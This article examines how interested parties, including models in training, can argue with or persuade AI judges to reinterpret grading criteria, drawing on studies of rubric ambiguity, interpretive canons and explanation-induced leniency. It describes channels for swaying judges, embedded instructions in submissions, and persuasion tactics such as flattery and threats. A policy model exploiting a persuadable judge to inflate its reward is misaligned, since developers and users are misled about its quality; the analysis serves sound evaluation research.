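# Lobbying AI judges to reinterpret grading criteria

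## AI judges, grading criteria and the parties with a stake in the verdict

An AI judge is a language model that grades a submission against written instructions. The submission can be another model's answer, a student's essay, a social media post or one side's case in a legal dispute. A criterion is a single written requirement for the submission, and a rubric is a set of criteria that together give a score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement.

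People turned to AI judges largely because of cost. Expert graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic methods, which compare an answer's wording with that of a model answer, often miss the meaning, as Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. A language model can apply a criterion written in ordinary prose without an answer key. But such criteria often allow more than one reasonable interpretation, and anyone whose grade depends on the choice has a motive to argue for one of them. Lobbying an AI judge means arguing, as an interested party or on behalf of one, to change how the judge interprets a criterion. An interested party is a person, organisation or model that gains or loses by the verdict.

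### What a judge receives and returns

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge as a function that takes an instruction and the material to grade, and returns a judgment, sometimes with a written explanation. The instruction contains the original task and the form of judgment required. It may also contain a rubric, weights for the criteria, or reference material such as a model answer.

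*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, has a fairly typical set-up. Its judge receives the legal problem, a reference solution and the solution to grade, always in that order and with no sign of who or what wrote the solution being graded. The judge scores ten dimensions, including correctness of the result, legal grounding and terminology. If the judge's output does not fit a fixed format, the software tries again.

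The simplest way to grade is to score one submission on its own. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the number. The template doesn't define these qualities or give a rule for weighing them against each other, so the judge has to decide both. A rubric can narrow that freedom, but how much depends on its form. Some rubrics describe what each score means. Others give only a quality and a range of scores, which, as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, leaves the rest to the model's own understanding.

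A judge can also compare two submissions and name the better one or declare a tie, or rank more than two. Its interpretation of a criterion then matters only if it affects the submissions differently. Two reports with the same gaps in their evidence, for example, may well tie whether the judge is strict or lenient. Comparison is of little use when there is no natural second submission, as Dev and colleagues note, and this is the case for most exam scripts and most moderated posts.

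*Autorubric*, a software framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), marks a submission item by item, sending each criterion to the judge in a separate request. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge returns MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS, with a sentence or two of explanation. Each criterion has a weight, and the program adds up the weights of the criteria met, subtracts any penalties, divides by the total of the positive weights and keeps the result between 0 and 1. One common setting excludes from the calculation any criterion the judge could not assess.

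Item-by-item marking shows an author exactly which criteria lost marks, which makes the feedback more useful but also helps anyone planning to dispute the grade. It does not make the criteria clearer, since "adequate" is as imprecise in a yes-or-no question as on a ten-point scale. A yes-or-no verdict also means that a modest difference of interpretation can decide whether an item gets full marks or none.

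### Three sources for five claims

The discussion uses an invented example throughout. A rubric for analytical reports includes the criterion "the report supports its main claims with adequate evidence". A submitted report makes five main claims. It cites sources for the three contested claims but not for the other two, which nobody in the field disputes.

The criterion has two readings, meaning reasonable interpretations of what it requires. The report fails on the strict reading, which requires a source for every main claim, but passes on the lenient one, which requires sources only for contested claims. The strict reading is supported by the fact that readers cannot check a claim without a source. However, few writers cite a source for common knowledge, and the word "adequate" in the criterion seems to allow for that. The report's author, who wants it to pass, argues for the lenient reading.

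In this case, the author and the judge agree that the report has three sources, but they can still reach opposite verdicts because they read the criterion differently. Researchers can measure whether a criterion has two reasonable readings or one reasonable reading and one convenient one, but here both readings are assumed to be reasonable.

Suppose the evidence criterion has a weight of 3 in a rubric whose weights add up to 10, and the report meets every other criterion. It scores 0.7 under the strict reading and 1.0 under the lenient one. The author could also try to persuade the judge to answer CANNOT_ASSESS, perhaps because the rubric never defines "adequate". If the program then drops the criterion, the report gets a full score of 7 out of 7.

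### Where the verdicts count, and for whom

Benchmarks are the most familiar use of AI judges. Rao and Callison-Burch used ResearcherBench, one of the tests on which they ran their software, to compare research products from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It has 65 questions and 931 weighted criteria. The companies whose products are ranked care about the result, and sometimes one of them also runs the test. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark for clinical tasks, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians has the top score (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), and the grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Onyeije, 2026). OpenAI has a very direct stake in the verdict, since it built the test, supplied the judge and makes the top-scoring product. This is not evidence that the result was rigged. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a benchmark can check its judge against people, as *JHealthBench-L* (2026),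 a Japanese adaptation of the earlier HealthBench, did on 997 rubric items that physicians had marked.

The same verdicts can serve as rewards in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, and lists ambiguity as one of the properties of a rubric's language that affect training. The interested party is then the policy, the model being trained. It doesn't need to intend to persuade anyone, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly.

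In content moderation, the criteria are a platform's written rules. Meta said in May 2025 that large language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). By March 2026 it was testing more advanced moderation tools built on such models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Language models have taken over half of all human review requests, and Meta plans to have them handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts will continue to write the rules and that users can still appeal.

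Regulators have been more cautious about exams. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow an AI system to be the sole marker, because its rules require human judgement, and its *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls the technology "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". A July update kept the same regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British association of teachers of deaf children. Texas, by contrast, has used a scoring engine since December 2023 to grade longer written answers in its state tests, with people reviewing at least a quarter of the scores, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The engine learned from thousands of answers that people had already graded, so it is not an AI judge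 in the sense used here. In News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, a Harvard professor who advises the state firmly rejects the comparison with asking ChatGPT for a score. The stakes are high for Texas schools because their A to F ratings rest largely on these tests, and five failing years in a row at one campus can lead to a state takeover of the district.

In legal uses of AI judges, a person issues the final decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, offers an AI Arbitrator for construction and commercial cases decided on documents alone. Both sides have to agree to use it. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, they file position statements and evidence, the AI summarises and analyses them and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator revises and issues it. It is unclear how much of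 the decision the human arbitrator makes. A decision in Canada set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no glaring errors.

The use of AI in administrative decisions is at an earlier stage, and the closest example is from a company. In mid-2025 Meta began to hand most of its privacy and integrity reviews of new features to AI, according to heise. A product team that wants to launch a feature has a stake in the review, much as an applicant has a stake in a permit decision.

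| Use | Interested parties | What a favourable verdict brings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Model developers | A higher rank, customers, a claim to progress |
| Training rewards | The policy; its developer | Reward for the policy; an apparently better model for the developer |
| Content moderation | People who post or advertise; people who report posts; the platform | Reach and income; removal of a post; cheaper enforcement |
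| Marking | Students; schools and districts | Marks and places; ratings and freedom from sanctions |
| Arbitration | Claimants, respondents and their lawyers | Money, or not having to pay it |
| Internal and administrative review | Product teams, applicants | Permission to go ahead |

In several rows, the parties' interests conflict. A person who reports a post wants the rule read strictly, while the post's author wants it read leniently, and arbitration always has an opposing party. A student or a policy in training has no opponent, so any argument the judge receives in those cases will usually come from one side.

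### Four ways to reach the judge

An advocate is a person or model that argues to the judge for an interested party. The advocate may or may not have written the submission.

The first channel is text inside the submission. Our author could add a line to the introduction: "In keeping with professional practice, this report cites sources wherever a claim is open to dispute." The sentence is informative and perhaps true, but it also suggests the lenient reading to the judge, which must read it to grade the report. Hiding the author's identity, as *BenGER* does, doesn't prevent this, because the argument is in the text itself. This channel is the hardest of the four to close, and it is often the only one available to a policy in training.

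An explanation attached to the submission, such as a cover letter, can make the same case at greater length. But a judge could grade the report without the letter, so whoever runs the grading can decide whether to pass it on. In arbitration, the position statement is itself what the judge must assess. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* remarks that the tool does not "rewrite parties' incentives", and there is no reason to expect lawyers to write less persuasively for a machine. It is less clear who reads the parties' later comments. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote at the launch that the AI bases its draft award on the parties' feedback on its summaries, whereas AAA describes that feedback as material for the human arbitrator. If Mayer Brown is right, the comments give the parties a second chance to lobby the AI judge, but if AAA is right, they let the parties bypass it and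 appeal to the human arbitrator.

A challenge after the verdict can be more precise, because by then the author knows that the report failed on the evidence criterion and, if the judge gives reasons, why. The appeal can then focus on the meaning of "adequate". Appeals also come mostly from people who lost, and often they risk nothing by trying. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from ATPE, an association of Texas educators, reports that the Dallas school district asked Texas to rescore more than 5,400 written answers and that about 35% received higher scores after human review. District officials say this result casts serious doubt on the scoring engine. It may, but a district presumably picks the answers it thinks the engine marked too low, so 35% is not the engine's error rate. Challenges are also a safeguard, and Ofqual treats the right to challenge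 a mark as basic to public trust. Its concern is nearly the opposite of lobbying, because an AI system's explanation of a mark may be so unreliable that a student has nothing solid to argue against.

The last channel is influence over the wording of the criteria before anything is submitted. An association of report writers might ask for "adequate evidence for contested claims". If it succeeds, neither our author nor any later one needs to argue. Small edits can be enough. *Case as Judge* (2026), on moderation by language models that receive the rules in a prompt, notes that minor changes in wording or presentation can alter decisions about the same content. Much of this influence is legitimate, since the people a rule affects often know where it will go wrong. Meta says that it consults outside groups when it revises its rules. Such influence is easier to defend when it happens in public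 and before anyone knows whose submission will benefit. A company that writes the criteria for a benchmark on which its own products compete meets neither condition.

Closing all four channels would make lobbying impossible, but it would also keep information from the judge. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and so needs deliberation and appeals. Our report's author may be right about the lenient reading, and may know things about the field that the judge does not.

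The question is how persuadable a judge is, meaning how much its verdict depends on the arguments it is given when the submission stays the same. A judge could be given the same report, with the same three sources for the same five claims, along with a good argument for the lenient reading, a bad one, or none. If the verdict changes from UNMET to MET, it matters how often that happens, whether a sound argument changes it more reliably than a merely fluent one, and whether an opposing argument would change it back. It also matters whether a model in training can find the same weakness by trial and error. If the weakness is real, the people who run the grading need a way to settle what "adequate evidence" requires that still takes authors' valid objections into account.

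## When a criterion has more than one reasonable reading

The author who wants a pass for three sources and five claims has a case only because "adequate evidence" can reasonably be read in more than one way. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) call an instruction ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify a single interpretation, and vague if it does not show where to draw a line. In their example of ambiguity, a rater must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may answer no, knowing the word as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, knowing it as a slur from the Second World War.

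The evidence criterion is ambiguous because it could mean that every main claim needs a source or that only the contested ones do. A note from the rubric's author could settle that, but the criterion would still be vague, because the judge would have to decide whether a source such as a blog post is good enough.

Careful drafting can't remove all doubt about how to read a criterion. *Causal Artificial Intelligence in Legal Language Processing*, a review of research on legal language, retells the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's harder to say whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this the open texture of law, and thought it unavoidable when rules use general words. A drafter can add a line about bicycles, but that won't settle whether the rule covers electric scooters. Similarly,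 a judge using a criterion written with journal articles in mind will eventually have to grade a report that cites an AI-generated summary.

Some drafters also make their wording ambiguous on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislators who disagree can all vote for a law that each reads in their own way, and that broad wording is better suited to events nobody foresaw.

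### Readings, mistakes and noise

A judge that finds only two sources in a report with three has made a mistake, which anyone can show by pointing to the third. A judge that returns MET and then UNMET for identical input is noisy. Neither problem is evidence that the criterion is ambiguous. Noise can be considerable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models scored each response ten times, and at least a fifth of the scores differed from the model's most frequent one. Those judges gave ratings without a reference answer, and yes-or-no verdicts on a single criterion may well be less noisy.

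*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation in human ratings to real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. Suppose 100 graders read our report and all think either verdict is defensible. If they have to choose, perhaps 70 will fail it to be safe. The record then shows a 70 to 30 majority for UNMET, just as it would if 70 graders held the strict reading and 30 the lenient one. The paper proves that nobody can tell from forced choices which answers graders would have accepted, even if no grader makes a mistake, unless the answer options let graders show this. The remedy is to let graders tick every answer they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe".

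This matters because researchers usually check an AI judge against the majority label. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. "Rating indeterminacy" means that an item has more than one correct rating. Standard checks sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with the tick-all-that-apply method.

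The 2024 framework proposes counting a judge's answer as correct if it is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instruction. By that standard, MET and UNMET are both correct for our report. That seems fair to a judge grading a single item, but it doesn't ensure that authors are treated equally. A judge could pass one report on the lenient reading, fail an equally well-sourced one on the strict reading, and still get a perfect score. Lobbying could easily lead to this, because the judge might apply the lenient reading only to the author who argued for it.

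### Measuring disagreement among reasonable interpreters

He and colleagues offer a way to measure how open a rule is. They imagine a set of interpreters, each with a strategy for reading rules, and count a strategy as reasonable if it meets three conditions. It must rely on the text of the rule, it must have some legal or practical justification, and the reasoning that leads to a verdict must be coherent. Each interpreter then decides whether a given case complies with the rule. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, the disagreement about the case is the Shannon entropy of those shares:

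D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With 12 interpreters and two possible verdicts, a 12–0 split gives 0 bits and a 6–6 split gives 1 bit, the maximum. For a 9–3 split the sum is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81. The measure rises quickly at first, so a single dissenter gives 0.41. It does not depend on which side is in the majority, and a dissenter who has misread the case counts as much as one with a good argument.

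He and colleagues had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules. They adapted the rules from Claude's constitution, a list of principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its model. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Disagreement was most common for a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", occurring in 94% of conversations. A rule on respecting freedom of thought and expression had one of the lowest rates, at 21%.

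The models probably disagreed partly because many rules had little to do with the conversations. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, a literal reader may find that the reply fails to recognise any right to equality, while another reader may think the rule irrelevant. Both readings are defensible. But it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is of this kind, because the prompt asked the models for only a verdict and a confidence score. Without explanations, nobody could check whether the reasoning behind a verdict was coherent, which is one of the paper's own conditions. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may agree more often.

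The same experiment tested how the models read rules by default. Each model judged the cases once without guidance, once with an instruction to stick to the plain words (Narrow) and once with an instruction to serve the rule's purpose (Broad). Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned towards Broad on average, but the lean varied by rule, and most models leaned towards Narrow on a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and other harms.

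A broad reading can still be strict. The evidence criterion, for example, might be meant to let readers check what they are told, which supports the strict reading. The finding suggests that an advocate's argument from purpose will often match how the judge already reads criteria.

### Twelve strategies and two sides

Narrow and Broad are two of 12 strategies that He and colleagues adapted from canons of interpretation, the rules of thumb courts use to work out what a legal text means. The team took the canons from *Reading Law*, a 2012 treatise by US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and lexicographer Bryan Garner. Each strategy is a short instruction to the judge, but an advocate could also present it as an argument. The right-hand column below applies each one to the invented dispute about the five claims.

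| Strategy | Instruction to the judge | Possible argument about the five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Apply the plain words and do not guess at purposes | Strict: the text makes no exception for undisputed claims |
| Broad | Serve the purpose the rule's designer had in mind | Strict: readers need to check claims. Lenient: readers doubt only contested ones |
| Ordinary Meaning | Give words their everyday sense | Lenient: "adequate" means enough for the occasion |
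| Omitted Case | Do not stretch the rule to matters it leaves out | Lenient: the criterion never mentions citations |
| General Terms | Apply general wording broadly | Strict: "main claims" covers all five |
| Negative Implication | Treat what a list leaves out as excluded on purpose | Strict: only claims that are not "main" are exempt |
| Grammar-Based | Follow the sentence structure | Lenient: the evidence must be adequate for the claims taken together |
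| Whole Principle | Read the text as a whole | Lenient: the sentence is about support, and shared knowledge is support |
| Consistent Usage | Give a repeated term one meaning | None, unless "adequate" appears elsewhere |
| Surplus Meaning | Make every word count | Lenient: "adequate" must soften the demand somehow |
| Harmonization | Make the parts compatible | None, unless another part asks for brevity, say |
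| Specific over General | Let the specific part prevail | None, unless there is a specific rule on sources |

Some of these arguments are weak, but none is absurd, and each side has several. In 1950 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn claimed that this is true of law generally, with two opposing canons on almost every point. He listed 28 pairs in columns headed "thrust" and "parry". For example, if one lawyer argues that listing some things excludes all others, the other can reply that the list only gives examples. Llewellyn concluded that a lawyer can't win a case with a canon alone and has to persuade the court by other means, chiefly by showing that the interpretation makes sense of the situation.

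Scalia replied in the 1990s that many of the parries were never accepted canons, and that most of the others only show that the thrust has limits. He held that a canon is one indication of meaning, which stronger indications can outweigh. Work on computer models of legal reasoning treats canons similarly. *Argumentation and explanation in the law* describes them as patterns of argument with built-in exceptions. For example, a term has its ordinary meaning unless there is a reason to read it differently. When two canons conflict, the judge compares the reasons behind them.

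Scalia's reply is a good defence of canons as an aid to an impartial judge. It is weaker when an advocate is lobbying the judge, because the advocate can argue about a canon's weight as easily as about its content. A judge that has heard only one side's canon also has to think of the opposing canon itself.

The data from He and colleagues allow a rough test of Llewellyn's claim. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, all 12 strategies in turn and looked for the combination that split its verdicts most. If every canon had an equally strong opponent, the verdicts should split on every rule. The highest average entropy was 0.54 for a rule on minimising existential risks to humanity, but only 0.04 for a rule against threatening or aggressive responses. Changing the strategy made little difference to verdicts on specific prohibitions. However, most ordinary chatbot replies are not threatening on any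 reading, whereas Llewellyn was writing about appeal cases, in which both sides usually have an argument to make. Appeals against a grade are more like his cases than like a random sample of chats.

An advocate would need only three or four of the 12 strategies, since adding more produced almost no further disagreement. Narrow, Broad and Negative Implication most often caused verdicts to differ.

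Disagreement among models is a poor guide to how far an argument about interpretation could move any one of them. The five models disagreed most about the equality rule, but changing the interpretive strategy made the least difference to Qwen2.5-32B on that rule, with an entropy of 0.03. The five models mostly agreed about the rule on freedom of thought, yet it had one of the highest entropies when Qwen2.5-32B switched strategies. Anyone checking a rubric for weak points should therefore vary the interpretive instructions as well as the judges. This test still differs from lobbying, because the researchers told the model which strategy to use, while an advocate can only recommend one.

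### The same rule in a longer list

A judge's reading of a rule can also change when nobody argues for a different one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe a parent who asks a chatbot for a simple yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot answers that it is generally safe for short-term use, gives a dose, and adds that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 5.5 whether this broke the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which leaves the line between information and advice vague. It answered yes, because a dose and a personal recommendation for a child go beyond general information. When the researchers gave it the same exchange with 57 rules, including that one, it noted the lack of a safety disclaimer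 as a minor concern and found no violation of any rule.

The full experiment used six recent judge models and 500 conversations, with five repetitions of every request. The 57 rules came from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Each judge gave verdicts on all 57 rules in a single request, and also on each rule in a separate request. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and in almost all of these cases the judge was more lenient when given the full set. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as "Be warm". But the judges were also more lenient on 15 of the 20 rules at the "root" level, which neither developers nor users can override. All six found fewer violations in the full set of a rule against pursuing objectives other than those given.

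The paper also reports how often a judge contradicts itself. If breaking any rule breaks the set, the verdict on the set should match the most serious of the separate verdicts. The two differed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and in 40–80% with all 57. These figures need careful interpretation because a longer list gives random errors more chances to affect the result. A judge that wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time would flag at least one of 57 in about 68% of conversations, even if it read every rule the same way each time. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the readings shift. When judges gave individual verdicts and an overall verdict in the same response, the two almost never conflicted, which rules out a simple failure to combine the verdicts correctly.

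It is harder to say which verdict is right. Lawyers accept that the surrounding text can affect the meaning of a provision, and one of the 12 strategies is to read a text as a whole. A prompt with only one rule may also make a judge too quick to find violations. But in its reasoning on the melatonin case, the judge cited no other rule that would excuse the answer. Either verdict is defensible in another example on Liao and colleagues' project page, where a chatbot tells a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a much drunker driver. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, treated this as encouraging an illegal act when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but called the advice safe behaviour when given all 57 rules.

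This study used only the headings of rules from the Model Spec, without the explanations that accompany them. Liao and colleagues expect judges to do worse with full documents, which are more complex. They may be right, but the explanations might also clear up some of the ambiguity in the headings.

If rubrics behave like these rules, an interested party could soften a criterion without changing its wording by proposing other criteria to accompany it. An author could also legitimately ask the judge to reconsider a failed criterion in light of the whole rubric. Software that sends each criterion in a separate request, as *Autorubric* does, would probably grade more strictly than software that sends the full list in a single prompt.

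Liao and colleagues tested several fixes. Forcing the judge to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict made three models more consistent and two less so. Stating which rules take priority also helped three models and made two worse. In another approach, one model amended the rules while another searched for cases that were still unclear. The two best rewrites removed a contradiction in 18% and 21% of all test conversations, and introduced one in only 4%. Both added explicit priorities and exemptions. The researchers warn that people should check such rewrites before using them.

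Training had a larger effect. The team rewarded one judge, Gemma-4-31B, when its verdict on the full set of rules agreed with its separate verdicts on each rule, and its rate of contradiction on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. The judge changed 36% of its full-set verdicts but fewer than 4% of its single-rule verdicts, so it had moved towards the stricter readings. The researchers chose this direction, and they say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the full-set ones would have been equally valid. That would presumably have produced a more lenient judge.

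## Arguing about the meaning of a criterion, and other ways to change a verdict

Suppose the judge has failed the report that has three sources for five claims, and the author writes to the judge to object. If the verdict then changes from UNMET to MET while the report stays the same, something in the message changed it. The author may have convinced the judge that "adequate evidence" means sources for contested claims only. But a message can also change the verdict without changing how the judge interprets the criterion, and the two cases can look the same from outside.

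### Facts, readings, thresholds and instructions

The author might point to a fact in the report. If the judge missed the third source because it is in a note under a table, the author can correct the count just by giving the page number. If the judge already uses the lenient reading, this correction alone changes the verdict from fail to pass.

Alternatively, the author might argue for a particular reading of the criterion. They could concede that there are only three sources but argue that a writer doesn't need to cite what the whole field accepts.

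A message can also lower the acceptance threshold, which is how closely a report must meet the criterion to pass. The author might write that the report is careful work, that most reports have a gap or two, and that a fail would be harsh. This gives the judge no new fact and no interpretation of the criterion. If it works, the judge still interprets the criterion as requiring a source for every main claim, but it passes a report that falls a little short.

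Finally, the message might contain text that the judge follows as an instruction instead of weighing as an argument. The quality of the report then no longer affects the verdict.

Real messages mix these. "Nobody disputes the other two claims" is a statement of fact about the field, but it helps the author only if the judge holds the lenient reading, since a strict judge can agree with it and still fail the report. Vague words can also make it unclear whether the author is proposing a reading or asking for leniency, as when the author says that a blog post is good enough as a source. Asking which other reports would benefit helps to distinguish them, because a new reading helps reports with one particular kind of gap, while a lower threshold helps weak reports in general.

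In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners for the Thai bar graded an answer that reached the right result on both parts of a question but did not name the section of the law it relied on. All three agreed that the result was correct, but they gave scores of 1, 7 and 8 because the grading regulation allows two interpretations of such an omission without specifying which applies. A candidate who appealed against the 1 would gain nothing by proving that the result was correct, since the examiners already agreed on that. Three AI judges gave credit for the reasoning and deducted some marks for the missing section number, which put their scores closer to those of the two more generous examiners.

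An AI judge has to interpret a criterion even if nobody argues for a particular reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI rubric for political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that mean different things to different political traditions.

Judges also fill gaps in a rubric without saying so. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested what they do when criteria favour different submissions. Six open models, with reasoning switched off or absent, received the exact results of comparing two submissions on five criteria. They were told to withhold a verdict if each submission was better on at least one criterion, and not to count which submission won more criteria. The models made no mistakes when one submission was at least as good on every criterion, or when the two were equal. But in 1,345 conflicts, they named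 a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same submission in both orders of presentation, it chose the one that won more criteria, as the forbidden rule would.

Models with reasoning on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, but they can't follow a rule the rubric leaves out. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the actual texts and no rule for trade-offs, it named a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. An advocate who suggests a missing rule to such a judge may be competing with a choice the judge would otherwise have made without explanation.

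### Would the author accept the same reading for a rival?

An argument about what a criterion means can be honest. A useful test is whether the author would accept the same reading for a rival's submission. If the author argues that "adequate" sourcing means sources for contested claims only, a rival's report with sources for three of its five claims should also pass, provided the other two are uncontested. An author who would object to that is asking the judge for a favour.

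The test is harder to apply when a reading is general in form but helps only one party. Suppose the author argues that a claim needs no published source if it rests on the writer's own survey, and only this author has done a survey. The author can accept this reading for every rival because no rival can use it. It is better to ask whether the author would still accept it if a rival had done the survey instead. Whoever runs the grading can also apply the reading to a batch of old reports and see whose verdicts change.

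A reading that changes only one verdict deserves a close look, but it isn't proof of bad faith. An exam rule that lets candidates with a broken wrist dictate their answers is fair even if it helps just one person in the room. An exception should be judged by whether the reason for it fits the purpose of the criterion. If the criterion exists so that readers can check claims, a survey serves that purpose only if its data is published. An exemption for "reports commissioned before March" has no such reason behind it, even though its wording names nobody.

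The same problem can arise when a party is always on the same side. An insurer that only defends against claims can sincerely accept a very strict reading of "sufficient proof" for all claimants, because it will never be a claimant itself. The test therefore has to swap the parties' roles as well as their names.

Asking whether an author would accept the same reading for everybody also fails to catch laxity. When grades are pass or fail, most authors lose nothing if others pass, so our author could accept "any evidence at all is adequate" for everybody. The report's readers would object, but they are usually not there. A policy in training has no rivals, and there is no point in asking what it would accept. We have to ask the judge instead whether it would apply the reading to submissions from other models.

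An advocate, especially a model, can always say yes when asked whether it would apply its reading of a criterion consistently, so comparing verdicts on real or altered submissions is a better test. Even a clear failure shows only that the advocate is inconsistent. Its reading may still be correct, and passing the test doesn't show that a reading is correct either.

### Telling a lenient judge from a confused one

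A judge that starts to accept more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more lenient. Signal detection theory separates these two changes, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the formulas that psychologists use to do so.

We can model the judge's impression of each answer as a number that is higher when the answer seems more correct. Right answers get higher numbers on average, but each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two curves overlap. The distance between the two averages, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The judge accepts every answer whose number is above its threshold, c, which we measure from the midpoint between the two averages.

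Wrong answers then have an average of −d'/2. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the judge rejects a share Φ(c + d'/2) of the wrong answers. This is the correct rejection rate, or CRR. It also rejects a share Φ(c − d'/2) of the right answers, which is the incorrect rejection rate, or IRR. With z as the inverse of Φ, the two rates give both quantities:

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

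c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

A lower c means that the judge accepts more readily.

JUPE is a benchmark that measures how explanations affect these two numbers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges that can take both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and rated the proposed answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

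The image, the question and the answer stayed the same, and only the explanation changed. Judges saw the answer alone, with a plain justification, or with the chain of thought a model had written while producing the answer. They also saw explanations rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to flattery and threats. To test whether any text at all would have an effect, two controls used a generic paragraph about having examined the image carefully and a chain of thought taken from a different question.

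On average, judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right answers without an explanation. With a chain of thought, they rejected 28.6% and 11.7%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives:

| | CRR | IRR | z(CRR) | z(IRR) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.537 | −0.460 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.565 | −1.190 | 0.625 | −0.878 |

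The threshold fell by about 0.42, while d' rose by only 0.09. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and averaged them, the threshold fell by 0.45 and d' showed the same small rise, which was too small to distinguish from no change. So the judges were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as before, but they accepted answers more readily. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the judges also stopped rejecting many right answers, so accuracy alone doesn't show most of the effect.

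Ordinary explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers about as much as deliberate persuasion did. The rate fell by 12.7 points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with the persuasive versions. Some techniques produced much more rhetorical text than others, but this was unrelated to how far the rejection rate fell. An author who wants a more lenient judge may therefore do just as well by explaining the report as by praising it.

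The controls suggest that an explanation makes judges more lenient only if it supports the particular answer they are grading. The generic paragraph made judges slightly stricter, and the explanation from another question made all 14 much stricter, raising the threshold by 0.95 on average.

The effect varied widely between models. The eight open models lost about 20 points, and most of the proprietary ones lost much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers included explanations. The team ran the proprietary models at the lowest reasoning setting available, so they might resist better at a higher setting. Prompts that urged caution helped only some judges.

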